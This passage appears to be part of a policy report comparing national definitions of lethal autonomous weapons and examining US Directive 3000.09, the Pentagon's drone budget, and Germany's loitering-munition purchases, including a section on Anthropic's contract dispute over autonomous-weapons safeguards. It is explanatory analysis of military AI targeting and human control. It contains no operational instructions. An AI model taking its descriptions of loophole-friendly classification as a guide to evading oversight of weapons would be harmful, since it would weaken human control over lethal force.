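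That division matters legally because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Drone B's pilot can do so before the link fails, but Drone A's operator cannot do so in full because nobody knows at launch which object the drone will find. Sari concludes that the duty continues after activation, whereas the ICRC, by Sari's account, holds that the operator must fulfil it before launch.

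### China, France, Britain and Russia

China's 2018 working paper for the GGE listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention or control during the entire task, and cannot be terminated once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. China presented these as features of one weapon, so a system that lacks any of them is outside the definition. Drone A attacks only tanks and does not learn, so the definition excludes it even if its operator cannot recall it. The definition also excludes drones B and C.

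In 2022 China used the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and added an "acceptable" class of highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. Drone A is acceptable if its operator can call it back. If jamming has cut the link, it belongs to neither class. It isn't acceptable because nobody can suspend it, and it doesn't meet the definition of an unacceptable weapon because it does not learn.

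France would ban fully autonomous lethal weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Fully autonomous weapons operate outside human control and a responsible chain of command. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee described them as able to change their own rules of operation, including those on attacking targets, without commanders assessing the situation. Partially autonomous weapons may identify, classify and engage targets as long as commanders set the task and remain responsible. Drone A is probably partially autonomous, because an officer fixed the box, the time and the type of target. However, nobody assesses the situation around the tank it attacks, and a strict reader could call that an absence of command. Drone C is partially autonomous with the button on, but with the button off its classification is as uncertain as drone A's. Drone B is at most partially autonomous,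 since its software only completes a strike.

The United Kingdom once had the most demanding test. In 2011 its defence ministry wrote that an autonomous system can understand "higher level intent and direction" and that its individual actions may not be predictable. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* objects that this seems to require something close to general artificial intelligence. Drone A matches pictures against the category "tank" but does not understand why its commander wants tanks destroyed, so it fails the test, as do B and C.

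Britain repeated that wording in its 2017 doctrine but has since stopped relying on it, without adopting another definition. Its 2022 policy opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition, but ministers declined. Drone B would very likely satisfy the policy. Drones A and C might or might not, depending on who tested them, where the box is and what commanders know about it.

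Russia's working papers describe a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Either phrase could exclude drone A. A drone that destroys itself on impact is arguably ordnance, like a shell or a missile, and an operator who draws the box and launches the drone is arguably involved. If drone A dropped a bomb and flew home, only the second argument would apply. Drone A is therefore probably outside the definition, as is drone C with the button off, though Russia could read the wording either way for both. Drone B is clearly outside because a pilot picked its target.

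| Definition | Drone A: hunts any tank in a box | Drone B: finishes the pilot's strike | Drone C: A with a switchable button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva text, 2026 | Counts | Does not count | Probably counts (uncertain) |
| United States, 2023 | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Either, depending on mode (uncertain) |
| China, 2018 | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| France | Partially autonomous (uncertain) | At most partially autonomous | Partially autonomous (uncertain with button off) |
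| United Kingdom, 2011 | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| United Kingdom, 2022 policy | No fixed answer (uncertain) | Very likely acceptable | No fixed answer (uncertain) |
| Russia | Probably does not count (uncertain) | Does not count | Probably does not count (uncertain) |

Governments disagree least about Drone B, so buying terminal guidance alone seldom contradicts a state's declared position. They differ over Drone A because they disagree about what the words in the definition mean. Drone C is hard to classify for a practical reason as well, because the answer can depend on a setting that armies seldom publish.

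### Whether the Pentagon should rewrite its definitions

The June 2026 memorandum ordering an update of Directive 3000.09 reopened an old argument over what "autonomous weapons" means. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update rather than an overhaul, in response to a push to put AI into weapons while people still disagree about the term.

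A similar debate preceded the 2023 revision, which Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, describes as the first major one since 2012. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the original. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said no broad rewrite was needed, and noted that the Pentagon and a national commission on AI agreed. It did recommend that the Pentagon define newer terms, such as the "AI-enabled autonomous systems" in a 2021 memo on AI ethics. The 2023 glossary does not define that term, and the core definition barely changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" before "operator", but the directive defines an operator as a person, so the deletion did not change which weapons count.

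The Lieber Institute's complaint about modes is the better argument for changing the wording. The Pentagon could classify each weapon by the most autonomous mode it offers, which would make drone C autonomous whatever its crew does. Or it could classify each mode separately, so that switching off the button would move the drone into another class. Either change would fit in a sentence or two. A larger rewrite could widen the semi-autonomous class to include drone A, for instance by counting a type of tank as a specific target group. The United States could then describe drone A as semi-autonomous in Geneva, and would appear to comply better with its own policy although no weapon had changed.

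### Mines, air defences and homing missiles

Critics suspect that governments draw narrow definitions to exempt the weapons they own or want. The British test of 2011 is easy to criticize on these grounds, because it allowed ministers to renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon that existed. In 2018 another Lords committee called it clearly out of step with the definitions most other governments used. China's list raises the same suspicion. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of target, so a government gives up little by promising to do without one.

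The wording alone cannot prove a motive. China's 2022 paper supports a more charitable reading, in which the five features define what China would prohibit and other autonomous weapons fall into a separate class. The charge fits the American definition poorly, since that definition covers drone A and some air defences that the US Navy has used for decades. The suspicion is stronger where a government offers only the narrow definition and has no rules for the weapons outside it.

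Defenders of narrow definitions reply that broad ones cover far too many weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) says the usual definition covers "mundane platforms that have existed for decade[s]". The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It searches for incoming threats, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. China raised a similar objection to Brazil's idea of adding the moment of engagement to the Geneva exception. Its delegate said that since the First World War armies have had weapons that a passing target sets off, and that whoever lays one cannot know when it will fire.

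The reply works better for some of these weapons than for others. Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes mines. The Geneva text's exception covers fire-and-forget missiles aimed at a chosen target, and the Pentagon calls these missiles semi-autonomous. That leaves automatic air defences and a few older loitering munitions, such as Israel's Harpy, which Sari lists among the systems similar to Phalanx. A state that owns such weapons cannot honestly renounce everything in paragraph 25 unless it exempts them.

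A broad definition is hard to combine with a total ban but much easier to combine with rules on where and against what a state uses the weapon. The December draft would have had states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and restrict the weapons to military objects. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles already comes close to meeting these limits. Drone A also has a fixed area, time limit and type of target, but that area may contain a village, and its software may mistake a tractor for a tank.

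## United States policy and spending

In the United States, a weapon's classification determines who has to approve it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets conditions for weapons with autonomous functions and requires a few senior officials to approve some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not ban any weapon, contrary to a number of news reports. The approval procedure has mattered more since April 2026, when the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for one drone office that had received $225.9 million the year before.

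### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague because, as a 2018 US government paper explained, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually or pick each target. An officer who sends drone A, the tank hunter, into its 5 km box could therefore comply with the directive if the officer understands how the drone behaves and has good reason to expect only enemy tanks there.

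Some of the directive's other rules are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. Its controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. The armed services must test the weapon under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and their lawyers must review its legality. But the directive sets no maximum area, flight time or error rate, so two sets of officials could apply it conscientiously and approve quite different weapons.

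### Which weapons need senior review

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a legal review is complete (a preliminary one before development).

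| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode in which anyone intends it to act autonomously | No |
| Supervised defence of bases, or of vehicles and ships with people aboard, that fires at equipment in sudden or mass attacks | No |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles that fires at equipment | No |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | Yes, twice |
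| An approved autonomous weapon whose algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed substantially | Yes, twice again |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that fire at equipment, so a base-defense gun that selected human targets would need review even if a soldier could stop it.

These rules are clearer than the definitions about drone C, which has an operator-approval button that software can disable. If the Pentagon intends to use the drone with the button off, the drone counts as having an autonomous mode and needs review. If the mode exists in the software but nobody intends to use it, the drone can proceed as semi-autonomous. A regional commander may not later switch it to autonomous use without specific approval.

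Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Noah Tan notes that Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Outsiders can see what the software can do, but whether a weapon needs review depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it, which is usually set out in documents they cannot see.

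In large programmes, formal development begins at a set milestone, after early research and prototyping. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. An office could therefore buy small batches of an autonomous weapon and experiment with them for some time before the first review was due.

### Waivers and what Congress learns

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch counts among the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver covers only the review and its approvals. The general requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm compliance. That confirmation is probably most useful in a war, when the pressure to skip steps is greatest.

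It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required one for any weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The outlet inferred that either no programme had been autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or those that were had received waivers. DefenseScoop (2023) asked again after the directive was revised, and the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

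Congress has since required the Pentagon to provide more information. Under a 2023 law, it must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. A law passed a year later requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver. These laws do not require it to inform the public, so a waiver could exist without outsiders knowing. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

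### Whether the rule has changed

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it also put the directive on a fixed cycle of yearly reviews for the first time. The stated aim is to keep up with AI while respecting the chain of command. No update had appeared by late September, so the January 2023 text remains the one to compare with the spending.

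The delay overlapped with the last round of talks in Geneva, where American diplomats reportedly got safeguards similar to those in the directive removed from the agreed text. The administration may not have wanted to promise other governments safeguards it was about to rewrite at home, though no official has given that explanation.

Congress was also drafting rules for autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defence bill on 10 June that would write the existing review into law and define what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. It also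 urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to cover many of the same issues in its own update, with more discretion.

Officials sometimes describe the current rule as stricter than it is. In June a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and it sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved. The statement may still be true as a description of practice. Noah Tan found no report of the United States fielding an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it had not fielded one.

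No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has bought or fielded a weapon without a review the directive required. Such evidence would be hard to get, because the department publishes neither its reviews nor its reasons for deciding that a weapon is exempt.

### The $54.6 billion request

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is at the centre of the fiscal 2027 budget request. It tests drones and the software that runs them, working with the companies that make them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the increase in the group's funding at 24,070 per cent. The percentage is calculated correctly, but the two figures it compares cover different things.

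The $225.9 million for 2026 funded one small office, while the 2027 line combines much of the whole department's drone spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the 2027 line was for "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, operations, training and upkeep. Much of that work already existed. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, the fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems and was the first to list them as a separate category.

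| Comparison | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG, all money | $225.9 million received | $54.6 billion | about 242 times |
| DAWG, ordinary budget only | $225.9 million received | $1 billion | about 4 times |
| All autonomy in 2026 against DAWG in 2027 | $13.4 billion requested | $54.6 billion | about 4 times |
| All autonomy in 2026 against drones and counter-drone systems in 2027 | $13.4 billion requested | $75 billion | about 6 times |

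The $75 billion comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) and includes the DAWG money. The last two rows compare categories that do not match exactly, since the $75 billion also covers defences against drones. Even so, a four- to sixfold rise, which would still be very large, is much closer to the truth than a 242-fold one.

The Pentagon official said DAWG would have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion but could spend it in two. Spread evenly, that is about $11 billion a year over five years or about $27 billion a year over two. The department plans to spend more in the early years and then scale back, to keep factories running without building too many drones.

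Only $1 billion of the money was in the base budget. The other 98 per cent was requested through a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, gave three reasons for this: the department would have more time to commit the money, the increase was meant to happen once, and the technology was changing quickly. The Pentagon's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" within a $350 billion reconciliation request. If DAWG's share falls under that heading, as the group's name suggests, it makes up about half of the $102.5 billion.

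Breaking Defense judged another reconciliation bill unlikely, with elections due in November. In early September the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the House had proposed to authorise $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon wanted for selected weapon systems, but this was discretionary money, which Congress provides through its regular yearly bills. Authorisation only permits a programme, and a separate appropriation has to fund it. The report still described the reconciliation money as a Pentagon proposal, so at that point the $53.6 billion was on the lowest rung of the evidence ladder. Citing it as spending requires evidence that a later law provided it.

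### How much would pay for choosing targets

Officials described the DAWG line by type of spending, such as procurement or training, and by broad purpose. Neither description shows how much would pay for the critical functions. News outlets also carried slightly different accounts of the type of spending. Breaking Defense reports the whole sum as research and development money, while the official who spoke to Task & Purpose listed procurement and upkeep. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure for the Joint Staff, partly reconciled these accounts by explaining that the military can buy items with research money, though typically not in large lots.

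Of the $13.4 billion in the 2026 request, about $12 billion was for aircraft, surface vessels, underwater systems and ground vehicles. The remaining $1.4 billion or so, about a tenth, was for things not tied to one type of vehicle, which is where shared software would be. As a crude estimate, the same share for DAWG in 2027 would be about $5.5 billion.

The true figure could easily be half or double that. Shared software includes navigation, communications and formation-keeping, none of which is a critical function, but the price of many drones already includes target-recognition software. The estimate mainly suggests that most of the money would pay for airframes, engines, boats, warheads and the people to maintain them. A drone budget of this size is therefore weak evidence of a plan to remove people from targeting.

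Target-selection software could be important even if it receives a small share of spending, because the amount spent on it is a poor guide to how many weapons will be able to select targets. Once engineers have written a program that recognises tanks, installing it on ten thousand drones costs little more than installing it on one hundred, apart from any extra processors.

### From Replicator to a new command

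DAWG took over from Replicator, which the Biden administration announced in August 2023. Replicator was meant to field thousands of cheap drones that commanders could accept losing, within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China in the Pacific. The Pentagon asked for $500 million for it in fiscal 2025. Hundreds had been delivered by the deadline, according to press reports in 2025.

Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* attributes the shortfall partly to the drones themselves. Some had persistent technical faults, some were little more than concepts when the Pentagon chose them, and others were too expensive or slow to build in quantity. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials kept moving money from elsewhere, which annoyed Congress. The article argues that Replicator never obtained software that could command large mixed groups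 of drones. It does not count the rules on autonomy among the main obstacles. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and gave its work to DAWG.

The Pentagon has reorganised its drone work several times since. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems and defences against them in July 2026. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, announced its own autonomous warfare command to work with DAWG. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the command will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has to develop and buy its own equipment. *Hegseth, service secretaries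 discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported in October that each service will also set up a component of the command.

The command was still mostly a plan in early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo from the team setting it up. The team must discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander to the president by 7 January. It aims to have a first working version by 1 October 2027. Creating a unified combatant command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass one. The Senate committee's June bill would also have created a robotics and autonomous systems command, so the idea had some support in Congress before Hegseth announced it.

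The new command could change how Directive 3000.09 works even if the text stays the same. The directive makes the services responsible for designing, testing and legally reviewing weapons, and combatant commanders responsible for using them as approved. A command that both buys drones and directs operations would have both responsibilities. Special Operations Command already does, and officials outside the new command would still conduct the senior review. But officials who need a weapon quickly would have more influence over whether it counts as semi-autonomous, and therefore whether it goes through that review.

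### Uncrewed jets and swarm software

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is the Air Force's programme for uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, carry sensors or missiles, and cost much less than the fighters. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first prototypes, which flew in 2025. The Air Force describes the jets as taking direction from a human pilot. A jet that flew its own route but fired only at aircraft the pilot had picked would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review, however sophisticated its flying. A jet that the pilot could tell to attack any enemy aircraft in a given area would need review, even if it came from the same factory at the same price.

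In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, said it had chosen Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to develop software that would coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon did order swarm software, which qualifies the Defense One article's criticism, but the order does not show that the software worked. According to the article, the Pentagon more recently picked Shield AI to put its Hivemind piloting software into LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone.

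"Coordinate" can mean very different things. The drones may avoid each other and divide up an area to search. They may also divide up targets that an operator has already picked, which the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do. If they look for targets themselves and decide which drone attacks which target, the swarm is autonomous.

Noah Tan describes how a swarm could move from one category to another during a mission. A brigade launches drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, which fits the directive's idea of a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, or who would be responsible if they hit something else. The answer would depend on the brigade's orders, and the software contract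 would be the same either way.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in early 2026 showed which options the Pentagon wanted to keep open. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

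Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might be necessary for national defence. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance, but that a private supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out.

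The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position in the dispute general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that the military relies on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that observers largely saw the termination rule as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic, which was still under way when the memorandum was issued.

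The dispute is weak evidence that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in control of a weapon. Military buyers generally dislike limits set by suppliers, and the department might have fought the clause without ever expecting it to matter. The safeguards also did not stop the department from using Claude for decision support. NOTUS reports that such models help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war.

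The dispute is better evidence about who sets the limits. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09 by itself, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract. By insisting on "any lawful use", it tried to ensure that the only limits on its autonomous weapons were the law and its own rules.

### Whether the spending contradicts the statements

United States spending on military autonomy mostly does not contradict the country's declared policy. The United States has never promised to forgo autonomous weapons. Its domestic policy requires approval for some of them and allows others without senior review. In Geneva, it has argued for guidance instead of new law. A large request for drones, most of which would probably be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, is consistent with both positions.

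The Defense One article argues that there is a conflict because no person can approve every strike when thousands of drones attack at once. That would be a problem if the directive required a person in the loop, as the official told NOTUS it does. It is less of a problem under the directive itself, which lets a commander exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target for a whole swarm. It is debatable whether such a decision would be careful enough to count as "appropriate", but the Pentagon has left itself a lot of room to decide.

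The contradiction is clearer in the testing budget. The directive justifies allowing these weapons by requiring rigorous and realistic tests, and it makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for setting the standards and checking the results for weapons under that office's oversight. According to Liang, the budget request that sought $54.6 billion for DAWG would also have cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The services do much of the testing themselves, so testing would have continued, but the office would have had much less money to provide independent testing for far more weapons.

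## European governments that back rules and buy strike drones

Several European governments have promised more in Geneva than the United States, which has made few commitments that a weapons purchase could break. In 2022 France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other states proposed a two-tier approach that would ban only lethal weapons working entirely outside human control. Austria presses harder for a treaty than any of them, while the United Kingdom has not asked for one. No public evidence shows that any of the five governments named here has bought a weapon that its declared rules would bar. Germany is the best test, because in 2026 its parliament approved loitering munitions from three makers. The ban that Germany supports would allow those orders. The public documents do not settle whether the drones will also meet Germany's conditions for human control, which depends on how crews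 use them.

### Human control as Germany defines it

German politicians argued for years over whether the country's armed forces should have armed drones of any kind. By 2026 the government was defending AI-supported loitering munitions as part of a credible deterrent. Members of the far-right AfD party asked it how Germany could argue for bans in Geneva while helping NATO to write technical standards for the same systems. In its reply, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the government distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons and wants an international ban on them, and it wants rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

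Much therefore depends on what counts as human control. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the AI policy of the German defence ministry (BMVg), took effect on 9 April and distinguishes human control from human interaction. Under the policy, people take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires their involvement. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

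The ministry then lists the conditions under which Germany and France consider control sufficient. The people responsible for a weapon must be properly trained, understand how it behaves in its surroundings, and be able to judge its reliability. They must define each mission precisely, including its goal, target types, duration and area. They are also accountable for any violation of international humanitarian law. The conditions do not require anyone to approve each strike. An officer who sent drone A into its 5 km box for thirty minutes to hunt tanks would have defined the mission as required. Whether the officer met the other conditions would depend on the testing and on how well the crew understood the drone's errors.

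The same policy defines lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly in a footnote that the ministry coordinated with the foreign ministry. Such a weapon's main purpose must be to use lethal force only against people. It must work without any human influence or control, and it must assess its situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it. Drone A falls outside this definition because it hunts tanks, follows limits that an officer set and does not learn. China's 2018 list also requires the weapon to learn.

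The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the text Germany accepted in Geneva five months later, in September. That text classifies systems regardless of their purpose, so a drone built to destroy tanks can be a lethal autonomous weapon under it but not under the footnote. The difference matters less because the ministry applies its conditions for human control to all weapons with autonomous functions, however the footnote classifies them. It would matter a lot if Germany signed a ban and then applied its own definition to it.

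### What the Bundestag approved

The purchase began with tests in 2025. That April, the Bundeswehr announced two contracts for loitering munitions that combat troops would try out (Fiorenza, *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*). DroneXL (2026) reports that in trials that October, all 17 test flights of the HX-2, a 12-kilogram drone from the Munich company Helsing, succeeded. The Virtus, a larger drone from the Berlin start-up Stark Defence, missed its target in all four attempts. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, had no working demonstrator.

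On 25 February 2026, the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved first orders of combat drones from Helsing and Stark, worth about €269 million each. The defence ministry's plan had included options that could have brought the two contracts to a combined €4.3 billion. The committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for anything above that (Table.Media, *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits*, 2026). Defense News (2026) describes the €1 billion as coming on top of the first order. Lawmakers argued that the ministry could otherwise run up "billions in de facto budget commitments" without parliamentary control, according to Reuters, as quoted by DroneXL.

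The committee also required the ministry to report on progress, and the contracts let the government withdraw if a drone fails its qualification tests. These conditions matter because the Bundeswehr is training soldiers on the drones while still testing them, to save time, and could discover a serious fault after units have started to rely on the weapon.

The government also planned to buy Rheinmetall drones for up to €2.4 billion, according to Table.Media's *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones* (2026). Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall* (2026) reports that the committee approved the purchase on 15 April and the Bundeswehr signed a week later. The left-wing daily junge Welt wrote that the February caps would apparently apply to this contract too.

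| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus | Rheinmetall FV-014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | About €269 million | About €269 million | About €300 million |
| Cap before a new vote | €1 billion | €1 billion | Apparently €1 billion |
| Drones in first order | Several thousand, by press report | Several thousand, by press report | Not public |
| Range | Up to 100 km | Over 130 km | Up to 100 km |
| Delivery | For use in Lithuania in 2027 | From 2026, the full several thousand within two years of qualification | From the first half of 2027 |

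DroneXL puts each start-up's first order at several thousand drones. The exact quantities are not public. According to Resilience Media, they were blacked out in the procurement papers sent to parliament. If "several thousand" means at least 2,000 and the first orders paid only for drones, each drone would cost at most about €135,000. The true prices are probably lower, because such contracts usually include training, spare parts and launchers.

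On 8 September hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt offenbar erste Hot-Strike-Testkampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) reported that the Bundeswehr had apparently completed its first test campaign of the drones with live warheads. The Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25 per cent of them to hit their targets in combat. Two weeks later, Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026) still described deliveries as due to start soon. The armoured brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania will receive the drones first, and the army plans six drone units in all, the last five by 2029.

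The reported conditions cover money, progress and performance, but not who approves a strike. IMI (2026), an anti-militarist research group in Tübingen, complained before the vote that Germany was buying its first explicit attack drones with hardly any political debate, and that the public argument was about whether the drones worked. Much of the rest of that argument concerned the American investor Peter Thiel's small stake in Stark. The government holds that the Bundestag influences the rules for using weapons when it sets the terms of the mandate for each armed deployment. But a mandate comes after the purchase, when the drone's modes are already in its software.

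### What the operator of a German drone does

Ministers have said less about the operator than the drones' makers have. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius called the February approval an "important step", according to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa. The rest of his reported remarks on the day of the vote were about Thiel. The ministry's AI policy is still the government's clearest account of who decides on a strike, and it does not rule out strikes without human interaction.

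According to Defense News, loitering munitions of this kind fly to an area, analyse sensor data with AI and propose targets to operators at a safe distance. When an operator approves the attack, the drone locks on and dives. The operator therefore confirms the engagement, as with drone C when its approval button is switched on.

According to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, Helsing instead sees the HX-2 as a precision weapon with an operator "on the loop", and such drones can complete missions without human input. The process starts with a target that a person or a machine has already identified, and any reconnaissance vehicle can have found it. If a soldier picked the target from the video, the HX-2 does the job of drone B. If reconnaissance software picked it and nobody checked, the reconnaissance vehicle and the HX-2 together do the job of drone A.

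Helsing claims that jamming cannot stop the HX-2. Janes also infers from this that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets if it lost its link to the operator. That would make it drone A whenever the enemy jammed the link, which would happen often in a war with Russia. But Helsing's claim is company publicity and does not prove that the Bundeswehr's version has this function or that crews may use it. Rheinmetall calls the FV-014 an autonomous reconnaissance and strike aircraft, while its chief executive, Armin Papperger, promises that it will engage targets in a "fast, controlled and effective manner".

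These accounts put the same kind of drone in three different classes, but none of the classes is illegal under the rules Germany supports. Germany wants to regulate weapons with autonomous functions, including drones that hunt tanks within limits set by an officer, so the purchase fits its position on a ban. Germany's conditions for control depend on the limits set for the mission, the testing and the crew's understanding of the weapon. The Bundeswehr would easily meet them if it limited the drones to an empty stretch of front for a few minutes, but it might not if it let jammed drones search for new targets near a Lithuanian town.

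The answer can also change after delivery, because the contracts contain an innovation clause meant to keep the drones state of the art for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). The ministry's AI policy allows updates even during a mission, once the new software has passed validation. After every substantial change, it requires a new check that the system complies with law and ethical standards. This is stricter than the September text in Geneva, which no longer has a passage on modified weapons. But the German policy treats the legal weapon review as a separate procedure, and its passage on conformity checks does not specify whether a software update reopens that review.

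The Bundeswehr is also connecting the drones to each other. Spartanat (2026) reports that in April the Bundeswehr tested a network of reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions at the Ohrdruf training area, hitting both stationary and moving targets. The Lithuania brigade should have an operational version in 2027. Stark Defence's *STARK performs drone swarms in Bundeswehr Exercise* describes the aim as cutting the time between detection and engagement. An operator with less time has less chance to notice that a supposed tank is a tractor, even if the operator still approves every strike. The German conditions set no minimum time for that decision.

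When AfD members asked who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the German government replied that a legal assessment was possible only in a specific case. Its policy does place responsibility on the people who decide to use the weapon and set its limits, but does not set out how to divide that responsibility among a commander, a tester and a company that recently rewrote the software.

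### British spending and British silence

The United Kingdom's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament. That category covers boats, reconnaissance aircraft and supply vehicles as well as weapons. The review also promised a "digital targeting web", a network linking sensors to weapons, by 2027 at a cost of about £1 billion. Both promises are plans, so they are at the bottom of the evidence ladder. The targeting web may affect human decisions more than many of the drones will, but it would count as decision support, which the Geneva talks do not cover.

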